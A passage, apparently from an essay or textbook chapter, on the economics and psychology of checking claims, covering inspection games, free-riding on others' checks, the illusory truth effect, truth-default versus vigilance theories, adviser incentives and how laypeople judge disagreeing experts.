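- The seller is indifferent between lying and honesty when (1 − r) × g = r × f, where r is the checking rate, so the buyer checks at a rate of g/(g + f).

With C = £20 and L = £200 as before, and g = £50 and f = £150, the seller lies 10% of the time and the buyer checks 25% of the time. The table shows what happens when one of these four amounts changes.

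| | Lying rate | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 25% |
| Penalty tripled to £450 | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a check halved to £10 | 5% | 25% |
| Buyer's loss doubled to £400 | 5% | 25% |

Tripling the penalty does not reduce lying. The seller would lie less if the buyer kept checking as often, but she would then have less reason to check. As she checked less, he would lie more, until he was again lying 10% of the time. Cheaper checking does reduce lying, because the buyer is then willing to check even when a lie is less likely. Tsebelis concludes more generally that, in this kind of equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs changes only what the other player does.

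This depends on strong assumptions, one of which is that the buyer cannot commit in advance to how often she checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections who can commit to a random schedule, and finds that the other side then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. In the bicycle example, a buyer who committed to checking slightly more than 25% of the time would make lying unprofitable, at an average cost of just over £5. Without commitment, she expects to lose £20 whether she checks or not. Penalties would also become useful again, since a £450 penalty would reduce the checking she must commit to to slightly more than 10% of the time. A tax office or a magazine with a fact-checking department may be able to commit this way, but a private reader probably can't.

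Another assumption is that the buyer and seller meet only once. Bianco objects in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) that the game should be repeated. A seller who hopes for more business from the same buyer, or from her friends, has a reason to be honest that the single game leaves out. The players must also know each other's costs and gains well enough to find the equilibrium, and enough sellers must be willing to lie. If 95% of sellers would never lie, the buyer's risk is at most 5%, which is below her 10% threshold, so she never checks and the dishonest 5% can lie every time.

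The game also lets the seller only lie or tell the truth, whereas persuaders often decide how much evidence to publish. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) model a sender who pays to produce public evidence and an audience whose members can each then pay to learn the truth. Cheaper checking can lead the sender to publish less and leave the audience to check for itself. Under some conditions the sender publishes nothing, and people end up worse informed and worse off even though they check more often. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast this with a 2026 model by Yang, in which evidence costs the sender nothing and cheaper checking never makes the right decision less likely, at least when all states of the world are equally likely. So cheaper checking should make outright lies rarer in the simple game, but it is less certain to help an audience that depends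 on the persuader for evidence.

### Relying on other people's checks

When many people hear the same claim, one person's check can serve them all, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for it. Suppose a group of friends receives a message that has a 30% chance of being false, and anyone who acts on it if it is false loses £200. A perfect check costs £20, and whoever makes it tells the others in time. Someone who received the message alone would pay for the check, because it would prevent an expected loss of £60 (0.3 × £200). In a group, checking saves a member that £60 only if nobody else checks. If the members cannot coordinate and all behave alike, they end up checking just often enough that each faces a one in three chance (£20/£60) that none of the others will.

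With two people, each checks two-thirds of the time, and there is an 11% chance that neither does. With ten people, each checks about 11% of the time, and there is a 30% chance that nobody does. So the claim is more likely to go unchecked in the larger group. A larger group may therefore be a reason to doubt that "somebody would have noticed by now," unless some of those people can check much more easily or have much more to lose.

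In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) analysed a version of this problem in financial markets. In their model, traders can pay to learn part of a risky asset's return, and the rest is unpredictable. Traders who pay and learn good news buy the asset, which pushes up its price. Traders who have not paid can then infer some of the news from the price. As more traders pay, the price reveals more, and each of them gains less by paying. In equilibrium, those who pay do no better overall, after counting the cost, than those who only watch the price.

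This works only because prices are noisy. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so an uninformed trader cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Without noise, the price would reveal all the information traders had, and nobody would pay for what they could learn from the price for free. But then the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by paying for it, so there would be no equilibrium. Markets therefore cannot fully reflect information that is costly to acquire.

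The model also shows how far prices fall short. When some traders pay and others do not,

(variance of the return, given the price) ÷ (variance of the return, given the paid-for information) = exp(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, traders who rely on the price face about 11% more variance than those who paid. If the cost doubles, they face about 22% more. Extra noise makes no difference to this gap, because it leads more traders to pay, by just enough to offset it.

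Similarly, trusting a claim because it has survived public scrutiny is justified only if some people check it for themselves. Those people usually have less to gain than a trader does. A trader who discovers that a company's accounts are false can profit by selling its shares before others find out, whereas a reader who discovers that a rumour is false usually gets no reward for the time it took. Free-riding on other people's checking is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for rumours than for share prices.

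Lukyanov and Safaryan also let people in the audience learn what others have found. Wider sharing can leave people less well informed overall but still better off, because they do so much less checking.

### Do people check as the models predict?

In *Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking* (2017), Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar tested how the presence of others affects checking. They ran eight online experiments with 175 to 385 participants each, according to HealthDay. In the first, described in Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News*, 175 people marked each of 36 headlines on a simulated news site as true, false or for fact-checking. They earned small sums for correct answers. About half saw only their own username on the screen, while the others also saw the names of 102 people who were supposedly logged on.

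People who saw other people's names flagged fewer headlines for checking. Columbia Business School reports that across eight experiments, participants who believed they were in a group flagged 35% fewer statements on average. In another experiment, participants also checked fewer headlines when they were laid out like Facebook posts than when they appeared on a plain news site, whether or not other names were shown. Participants did not seem to notice the effect, and those in groups greatly underestimated how much the presence of others would influence them.

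Free-riding probably does not explain this result, although it would predict the same direction. Checking fell even in an experiment where researchers told people that they would work and earn money independently, so they had nothing to gain from anybody else's checks. Information Today Europe's *Fact checking and group think* adds that rewarding or penalising people for flagging headlines did not change the overall pattern. Jun, Meng and Johar think that people feel safer in a crowd and let their guard down, much as animals do in a herd. In support of this, participants in a group flagged nearly twice as many statements if they had first done an exercise meant to make them vigilant. People might still have this habit because, elsewhere in life, somebody in the crowd usually has checked. The experiments cannot show where the habit came from.

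A much larger study, *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked the link. People shared political links without clicking more often than neutral ones, especially when the politics matched their own. Meta's fact-checking service had identified 2,969 of the links as false, and Penn State reports that users shared these more than 41 million times without clicking. Conservatives accounted for 77% of those shares and liberals for 14%, probably because at least three-quarters of the false links came from conservative sites.

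Clicking on a link does not verify a claim, since someone who reads a false article only sees more of the claim. Some people who did not click may have read the story elsewhere. The data covered only links with at least 100 shares, and the pattern may differ for less popular links. Even so, if most people who share a link do not open it, very few can be checking it.

This is roughly what the cost-benefit rule predicts. Someone who shares a false story loses little, because most of the harm falls on those who believe it, so even a few seconds of reading may not be worth the effort. People also tend to think a story that matches their politics is more likely to be true, which lowers their estimate of p. But people who never weighed anything up and simply enjoyed passing on headlines they agreed with would behave the same way. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people are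 so bombarded with information that they do not stop to think.

A more direct test is to vary the reward for being right. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items. Half of the participants could press a button, up to nine times, to reveal whether an item was true. Some received a flat $3, and others also earned $0.20 for each correct answer. People with the button were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 54% for those without it.

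An unaided guess was wrong nearly half the time, so pressing the button was worth about 9 cents to someone on the bonus and took only a moment's effort. Under the rule, everyone on the bonus should have used all nine checks. They used about seven on average, about as many as those on the flat fee, and a later bonus of $1 per correct answer made no significant difference. Bodishtianu and colleagues conclude that people were not weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, and that limited attention explains the results better. Their evidence counts less heavily against the rule because people used about seven of the nine checks even without a bonus, which left little room for an increase. Some participants may also have been saving checks for harder items that never came.

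The findings on familiarity are more troubling. Participants were about 22 percentage points less likely to check an item they had heard of before, and they also checked less when they thought an item was easy to judge. But when they didn't check, they were not noticeably more accurate on familiar or easy-seeming items than on others. Bodishtianu and colleagues later showed 111 of the participants some of the same items again, along with new ones, and the participants were about 15 percentage points less likely to check the repeated items. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers had given everyone the correct answers at the end of the first session, and some people may have remembered them.

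### Judging the value of a check in advance

To apply the rule, a person needs to know roughly how likely the claim is to be false, how much harm it would do and how good the check is. The people who most need to check are often the least able to judge these things. Someone who knows nothing about bicycles cannot easily tell whether a rusty chain makes p 5% or 50%, or whether the mechanic is any good. She could investigate the seller or the mechanic first, but she would then have to decide whether that investigation was worth doing, and so on without end. Rational inattention has the same difficulty, because it assumes that people start with definite prior beliefs and know how much attention it takes to get information. Matějka concedes in a 2018 set of slides, *Introduction to Rational Inattention*, that it is "a stretch" to assume people optimise their attention, but calls it a natural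 benchmark.

One reply is that a rough estimate of p is often enough. If a hidden fault could cost the buyer £2,000, a £20 inspection is worth buying whenever p is above 1%, and even someone who knows little about bicycles can judge that the risk is higher than that. If the fault could cost her only £15, the inspection is never worth buying. She needs a good estimate of p only when the inspection cost and the possible loss are closer together, and a wrong decision then usually costs her less. This reply is weakest for rare disasters, where L is enormous and p is tiny, because there may be no way to tell whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million.

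People can also learn p from experience. A dealer who inspects 30 bicycles from one supplier and finds no faults can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% are faulty, the rate below which a £20 inspection costs more than it saves. The 30 inspections cost £600, which may be worthwhile for someone who buys hundreds of bicycles but not for someone who buys one. This works only if the supplier cannot tell which bicycles the dealer will inspect and the inspections reveal the faults that matter. For credence goods such as car repairs, a customer may deal with the same expert for years and still have little idea how often the advice was wrong.

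For most claims, then, a layperson has to estimate p from whatever is easy to see, such as how familiar the claim sounds or how confident the seller is. The participants who skipped checks on familiar news did much the same, although familiarity was almost unrelated to whether the news was true.

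## What do people rely on when they do not check?

People who do not check a claim use three sorts of information to decide whether to believe it, according to *Judging Truth*, a review by Brashier and Marsh. They start out leaning towards "true", because most of what they hear in daily life is true. They treat some feelings as signs of truth, above all the feeling that a statement is easy to take in. They also compare the statement with what they remember. The review leaves out research on persuasion, which adds cues in the message, such as its length, and cues about the speaker, such as being a professor.

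Brashier and Marsh argue that each of these habits makes people more accurate in general but also leads to predictable errors. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long defended heuristics similarly, arguing that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment. He calls a good fit between the two *ecological rationality*. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on that one. This often works because winning makes players famous, but it would fail if the player were famous for a scandal. Brashier and Marsh note that simple rules can match or beat statistical methods that use more information.

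The value of a cue can be written as a formula. Let t be the share of claims that are true in some setting, a the share of true claims that have the cue, and b the share of false claims that have it. The chance that a claim with the cue is true is

(t × a) ÷ [t × a + (1 − t) × b]

A familiar claim is more likely to be true than the average claim only if true claims sound familiar more often than false ones do. Suppose that 80% of the claims a person meets are true, and that half of the true ones sound familiar but only 20% of the false ones do. A familiar claim is then 91% likely to be true. If persuaders repeat their false claims until 60% of them sound familiar, the figure falls to 77%. That is slightly below the 80% for all claims, so a person who still takes familiarity as a sign of truth would do better to ignore it.

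### Repetition

Psychologists have studied familiarity mostly by repeating statements. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to judge claims such as "Divorce is only found in technically advanced societies". Participants rated claims they saw three times as truer than claims they saw only once. This is called the *illusory truth effect*. In a 2010 meta-analysis of more than 50 studies, which Brashier and Marsh cite, the effect was 0.39 to 0.49 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium.

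*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) pooled the raw data from 59 studies with 12,249 participants. Its estimates for true-or-false judgements imply that a typical person calls a typical statement true about 51% of the time when it is new and 66% when it is repeated. On rating scales, repetition raises the average answer by about 8% of the scale. *An overview of TED*, an online meta-analysis of much the same data, estimates the effect of repetition at 0.70 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.84. But it covers only studies with openly available data, which its compilers call a biased sample.

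In about three-quarters of the judging sessions that Lesche and Stump analysed, people rated the statements on the day they first saw them, after an average of four minutes. But Brashier and Marsh cite a study that still found the effect months later.

People also differ widely in how much repetition affects their judgments of truth. The standard deviation between people is about 10% of the rating scale, which is larger than the average effect. If the effect follows a bell curve, repeating a statement makes it seem no truer, or even less true, to about one person in five. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues tested 543 people in five sessions over 33 days and found that these differences behave like a stable trait (*Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, 2025). Nobody has convincingly explained the differences. Lesche and Stump describe attempts to link them to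 cognitive ability, scepticism or enjoyment of hard thinking, which mostly found mixed results or no link.

The usual explanation for the effect is *fluency*, the ease with which people process a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true. They may do this even when they have forgotten what the statement said. In one experiment, people read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open. A week later, the claim that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed seemed truer to them than claims on new subjects.

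In everyday life, fluency is often a fair guide to whether a claim is true, because people usually hear the true claim more often than any one of the many false alternatives. For example, they hear that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina far more often than they hear that La Paz or Lima is. Fluency is misleading when someone has a reason to keep repeating one particular falsehood, as an advertiser might.

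Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues tested whether people rely less on repetition when much of what they read is advertising (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, 2025). They showed 527 people 60 statements about invented brands, labelling some as advertising, some as results of scientific studies, and leaving the rest unlabelled. Advertising made up 60% of the statements for one group and 20% for the other. Both groups later rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between the groups. Repeated statements that had carried an advertising label did not get significantly lower ratings than other repeated statements, though the difference only just missed the usual threshold.

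In a second experiment, participants had to judge whether each statement was true when they first saw it, and repeated statements then seemed no truer than new ones. People can also learn to distrust fluency. Brashier and Marsh describe experiments in which participants changed how they used it after feedback showed that easily read statements were often false. People rarely get such feedback when they watch advertisements.

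### Does knowing better protect people?

Psychologists used to assume that repetition affects people only when they do not know the answer, so that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by hearing it repeatedly. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, challenged this assumption by comparing two models of how people judge a statement. Both models use three probabilities:

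- K is the chance that the person retrieves the right answer from memory.
- F is the chance that the person relies on fluency and so answers "true". It is higher for repeated statements.
- G is the chance that the person answers "true" when guessing.

In the knowledge-first model, people use fluency only if they fail to retrieve the answer, so they call a false statement true with probability (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]. In the fluency-first model, people search their memory only if they have not already relied on fluency, and the probability is F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G. Suppose that K is 80%, G is 50%, and F is zero for new statements and 30% for repeated ones. The models then predict the following:

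| | New statements | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements called true | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| True statements called true | 90% | 93% | 93% |

Fazio and colleagues' data fitted a model in which people judge a statement by its fluency, or how easy it is to process, before they use what they know. A model in which they use their knowledge first did not fit the data well. The fluency-first model predicts that repetition makes people much worse at telling true statements from false ones, while the knowledge-first model predicts that they become slightly more likely to say "true" but can still tell the two apart just as well.

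More recent work has reopened the question. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) ran three experiments that varied the share of true statements. Repetition again seemed to make people worse at telling true from false, but they could not rule out the knowledge-first model if people know different amounts about true and false statements. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found that the two models did about equally well on existing data, but that two new experiments with 324 people clearly favoured the knowledge-first model.

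How often people overlook what they know is therefore unsettled. It is less controversial that repetition can raise belief even in claims that contradict prior knowledge, and *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024) reviews this finding among others. Both models allow for it, because someone who usually knows the answer may sometimes fail to recall it.

### Ease of reading, pictures and existing beliefs

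A statement can also be easy to process for reasons other than repetition. According to Brashier and Marsh, people find statements more convincing in high-contrast print than in faint print, and from a native speaker than from someone with a foreign accent. They also find the rhyming "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than a version that ends in "unmasks". Ease is a poor guide here, since the contrast of the print does not depend on whether the text is true. These effects may also be less reliable than the effect of repetition. Schmidt and Heck describe the results for visual contrast as mixed.

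Pictures have a similar influence. People were more inclined to accept that the first windmills were built in Persia if they also saw a photograph of a windmill in a field, although the photograph was no evidence of where the first ones were built. About 90% of participants in such experiments do not notice that pictures affect them. Outside the laboratory, a picture often shows that something exists or happened, so relying on pictures is sensible when they bear on the claim and nobody has doctored them.

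Existing beliefs are usually a better guide than how easy a claim is to process. Participants were more willing to believe that Ojos del Salado is the highest mountain in South America than that the Nile is its longest river. Both claims are false, but more people know about the Amazon than about Aconcagua. Rejecting claims that conflict with what one knows works well for someone whose beliefs are mostly right, but it would lead someone who believes that camels store water in their humps to reject a zoologist's correct statement that they store fat. This habit protects people from new falsehoods but also makes them slow to accept new findings.

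Knowledge helps only if people use it. When researchers asked where the survivors of a plane crash should be buried, many participants suggested a place, missing the fact that survivors are alive.

### Length, figures and the person speaking

The length of a message can persuade people who do not follow its arguments. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that people learn the rule "length implies strength" because strong messages often contain longer and more detailed arguments. It cites a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be relying on heuristics agreed more with a message that gave nine arguments than with one that gave three.

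The number of arguments someone offers can be a sign of expertise, since people who have studied a question for years usually have more to say about it. But an extra argument strengthens a case only if it is sound and does more than restate the others, and readers can't tell that by counting arguments. A long case is also easy to produce, especially for AI systems, which can fit many claims into a short conversation.

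Other cues depend on how somebody came to have them. The table lists conditions under which each should help or mislead, on general grounds.

| Cue | Helps when | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | Somebody measured what the claim is about | The figure is made up or measures something else, like the two reversal rates for the Ninth Circuit |
| Confidence | Speakers find out when they are wrong and suffer for it | Speakers get no such feedback, as with the ear-print witness in *Dallagher* |
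| Credentials | The awarding body tested people on the matter in question | The speaker has strayed into another field, or nobody has tested the field's methods |
| Reputation | Earlier customers could judge the results | The service is a credence good, such as car repair |
| Likeability | The speaker is likeable because of past honesty | The speaker is merely charming |
| A polished website | Only established organisations can afford one | Anyone can buy a template |

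Majority opinion can be an excellent cue when people judge a claim independently, but a poor one when they copy each other. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, and they judge it independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the remaining one, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. A reader who sees that thousands of people have shared a story usually cannot tell whether they judged it independently or copied each other. About three-quarters of shares on Facebook came from people who had not clicked the link, so the number of shares is a poor guide to how many people have judged the story for themselves.

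### When do people weigh the arguments?

Two theories from around 1980 try to explain when people rely on such cues and when they think about the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo distinguished a *central route* to persuasion, in which people consider the arguments carefully, from a *peripheral route*, in which cues change their minds with little thought about the issue. Shelly Chaiken drew a similar distinction between *systematic* and *heuristic* processing. Her heuristics are simple rules that people have learned, such as "experts are usually right", whereas the peripheral route also includes influences that involve no rule, as when people warm to a proposal because they heard it over a good meal. Both theories predict that people think harder about arguments when the issue affects them personally.

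In a 1980 experiment, Chaiken gave people a message with either two or six arguments, from a likeable or a dislikeable source. The number of arguments had more influence on people with a personal stake in the issue, and the source's likeability had more influence on people without one. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman pointed out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981) that this result was ambiguous, because people can notice that a message contains many arguments without thinking about any of them. The number of arguments may itself have served as a cue.

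They therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was considering changes to its policies, and played each of them a recording that called for final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Three things varied from student to student:

- Half of the students read beforehand that the changes would come the following year, and the others that they would come in ten years, long after they had left.
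- The strong arguments used evidence such as rising test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak ones used opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.
- The students learned that the recording was based on a report either by a commission under a Princeton professor or by a class at a local high school.

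The source significantly affected how far students agreed only when the exam could not affect them. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who might have to take the exam than on those who would not. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, a later experiment with magazine advertisements, found the same pattern. Sports celebrities were more influential than ordinary citizens mainly among people who were less involved with the product.

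The uninvolved students may have been behaving sensibly. The cost-benefit rule for checking implies that careful thought is worth little to someone who will never take the exam, and a national commission probably does know more about exams than a high-school class. The students also considered the arguments when judging the source. Strong arguments raised their average rating of the author's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, whereas the commission's name raised it only from 5.7 to 6.8.

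The experiment also cannot show that the involved students came closer to the truth. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo defined strong arguments as those that mostly prompted favourable thoughts in people who had been told to think about them. The involved students therefore responded to arguments that people find persuasive when they think about them, and such arguments can still be wrong.

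### Do people believe first and doubt later?

Psychologists disagree about what people believe by default, before any of these cues influence them. The American psychologist Daniel Gilbert argues that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it. Rejecting it afterwards takes effort, so a distracted person may go on believing it. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and his colleagues asked people to learn supposed words from Hopi, a Native American language, by reading sentences such as "A monishna is a star". The word "true" or "false" followed each sentence, and sometimes a tone interrupted people while they were taking this in. Interrupted participants tended to remember false sentences as true, but not true ones as false.

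*Truth-default theory*, which the American communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, makes the less sweeping claim that people presume others are honest, usually without considering that they might be lying, until something arouses suspicion. The theory concerns how people judge speakers rather than how they understand sentences. Levine presents the presumption as sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time.

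When nearly all statements are honest, presuming honesty makes a listener right more often than trying to spot lies. If 95% of statements are honest, a listener who believes everything is right 95% of the time. Brashier and Marsh report that most people detect lies at a rate barely better than chance. A listener who tried to spot every lie might judge only 55% of statements correctly, whether honest or dishonest. Presuming honesty fails where liars are common, for instance among callers who ask for bank details, and it can be dangerous where a single lie does great harm.

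How strongly people lean towards belief depends on what researchers measure. When Brashier and Marsh's participants first saw unfamiliar, unlabelled claims, their average rating was only 0.3 points above the middle of a six-point scale. This suggests a mild tendency to believe what they read.

The illusory truth effect does not show whether people believe a statement when they first read it. Gilbert's account, that they do, can explain the effect, since they might still believe the statement later. But as *Illusory implications* points out, they might never have formed the belief, and the statement might just feel easier to process when they see it again.

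### The case for vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, propose that people have mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which screen speakers for competence and honesty and their claims for plausibility. They reject the idea that people trust by default and are critical only on special occasions. People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others, just as they can walk through a crowd without fear of collision while constantly monitoring where others are going, mostly without noticing.

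Part of the case for vigilance is evolutionary. A speaker gains by saying whatever has the desired effect on the listener, whether or not it is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile. Since people still listen to each other, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. This is a reason to expect some vigilance, but not a measure of how much. Language may have begun in small groups of relatives who had little reason to deceive one another, and believing by default would have served such groups well.

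Sperber and colleagues also question Gilbert's evidence, because participants had no use for the meaning of "monishna" and nothing interesting follows from learning that it is not a star. They cite a 2005 study by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov that used a similar method with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". Participants in that study did not automatically accept false statements. This seems to refute the claim that understanding always involves belief, but it does not refute the weaker claim that people believe most of what they hear unless something prompts them not to.

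Against the weaker claim, they argue that people who examine statements only when circumstances call for it must be able to notice those circumstances, and so must already be vigilant. Levine could agree that people notice warning signs and still hold that they do little more than that most of the time. The two sides then differ mainly in how much they think people monitor in the background, which experiments on word meanings can hardly measure.

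### What happens when people have something to lose?

Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles' heel of the truth bias?*, used a task in which falsehoods have consequences within the story. They played recordings of two fictional robbery reports to 72 Belgian volunteers. A man and a woman shared the reading of each report, and participants knew in advance which voice would give false information. The false details made one robber look worse, for example by describing violence, and the other look better. Participants then recommended prison terms and rated how dangerous each robber was and how likely to reoffend. Someone who ignored the false voice would have treated the two robbers about equally.

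Volunteers who received only a flat payment judged the first robber more harshly than the second, by about three-quarters of a point on average across the scales. Those promised an extra €5 per report for a fair sentence judged the two almost equally. In a second experiment, with 284 people online, the money helped only if people knew about it while they were taking in the information. Offering it afterwards did not undo the false beliefs.

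Volunteers on a flat payment were swayed by statements they knew to be false, even though nobody distracted them and the statements mattered to the story, so the irrelevance of Gilbert's Hopi words cannot be the whole explanation. But volunteers who could earn the bonus resisted the same statements, which should not happen if belief is an unavoidable part of understanding. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that believing is a strong default that people can override with some effort. The first experiment was small, and the difference between the two groups was less clear in a memory test than in the prison sentences.

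In Bodishtianu and colleagues' experiment on news items, by contrast, bonuses made no significant difference to how often people checked. Pantazi and colleagues told participants which information was false, so those with more at stake only had to keep track of it, whereas participants judging the news had to decide when to look for more evidence. More attention may help people use a warning they already have without leading them to seek one out. Attention may not be enough, though, because Pantazi and colleagues also report that in earlier work the bias persisted among professional judges and people who expected to have to justify their decisions.

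### Do people take a speaker's motives into account?

Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, asked a different question, namely how well people allow for a speaker's motives when they know what those motives are. In their model, an adviser cares partly about the listener's reward, R_L, and partly about their own, R_S, and chooses advice to increase

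λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

λ (lambda) measures the adviser's benevolence, from 0 for completely selfish to 1 for completely selfless. A rational listener infers from the advice why the adviser might have given it.

Suppose a credit card has a 50% chance of being the best one for the listener. A stranger with no stake recommends it 80% of the time if it is best and 20% of the time if it is not, so the recommendation raises the chance to 80%. A stranger who would earn $1,000 from a sign-up might recommend it 98% of the time if it is best and 90% of the time if it is not. That recommendation would raise the chance only to 52%, because the bonus is enough to explain the advice whether or not the card is any good. A close friend who would earn the same bonus might recommend the card 90% of the time if it is best and 40% of the time if it is not, which would raise the chance to 69%.

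In the first experiment, 626 Americans judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit-card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants trusted advisers less as the bonus grew, but the bonus reduced trust less when the adviser cared about them. Across the 16 combinations of relationship and bonus, average answers correlated strongly with the model's predictions (0.94 to 0.99 in the three scenarios).

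This pattern might also come from a crude rule, such as "distrust anyone who gets paid". A second experiment with 555 people therefore included cases in which the adviser and listener would share the benefits. In those cases, a larger incentive made people trust the advice more, which the model predicts but simple rules do not.

The results show that people can reason well about motives once someone has spelled them out, but they are weaker evidence that people do so unprompted. Each participant in the first experiment saw all 16 combinations of adviser and bonus, which made it obvious what to pay attention to. The correlations also compare averages, which can hide large differences between individuals. In addition, the researchers fitted three of the model's parameters to the participants' answers. In Bell and colleagues' experiment, participants had seen which statements were advertising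 but could no longer see the labels when they judged whether the statements were true. The motive was easy to understand, but it made little difference to their ratings.

Outside experiments, people often have to find out about an adviser's incentive before they can allow for it. Patients grow more sceptical of medical advice when they learn that drug companies have paid their physicians, but few patients will have looked this up. Even a well-meaning adviser may be wrong. A friend who earns nothing from recommending a credit card may know no more about credit cards than the person she is advising.

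## Can a layperson tell which expert to trust?

Suppose one surgeon tells a patient with back pain to have an operation and another tells him to avoid it. Both have studied the question for years, and he cannot settle it by looking at his own scans. Goldman called this the *novice/2-expert problem* in 2001. A scientist can judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's views with her own, but a layperson has no views on the subject that he trusts enough for such a comparison. He needs evidence about the experts that he can understand without their training.

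A layperson choosing between experts who disagree is like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five comparable kinds of evidence about experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

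On one definition, an expert is someone who knows a lot about a subject and can use that knowledge to answer new questions, whatever their reputation. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, describes a dilemma in choosing a definition. Defining experts by their public status makes them easy to find, but they may not deserve trust. Defining them as people who are reliably right solves that problem but makes them hard to find.

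### Watching the experts argue

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if laypeople cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can. Most of what an expert says in support of a conclusion is esoteric. The patient can't judge whether a bulging disc is pressing on a nerve, or how strongly that would favour surgery, but he can watch the surgeons argue. If the first surgeon answers every objection and the second answers none, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more.

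He distinguishes this from debating skill, but a layperson may not be able to tell them apart. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that a coach can train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even those the expert can't answer. This works because the audience cannot follow the content. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to come across better than genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A debate can therefore expose someone who has nothing to say, but it helps a layperson little when both sides speak fluently.

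### Counting the experts

The patient could also ask more surgeons and go with the majority. Goldman uses probabilities to work out how much each extra opinion should count, which depends on how the surgeon reached it.

Let H be a claim and X and Y two experts. When X endorses H, the odds that H is true are multiplied by

P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)

When Y then endorses H as well, the odds are multiplied again, by

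P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

Suppose H has a 50% chance of being true, and X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After X endorses H, H is 80% likely to be true. The table shows how much a second endorsement raises that probability.

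| Second expert | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | Chance that H is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Usually goes along with X | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Checks X's work and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Judges independently and as reliably as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If X and 50 people who copy X endorse a claim, while two independent and equally reliable experts reject it, the claim is 20% likely to be true. Goldman likewise says he would not advise laypeople to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists, even if there were more creationists.

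Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. He argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of relying on how many experts take each side.

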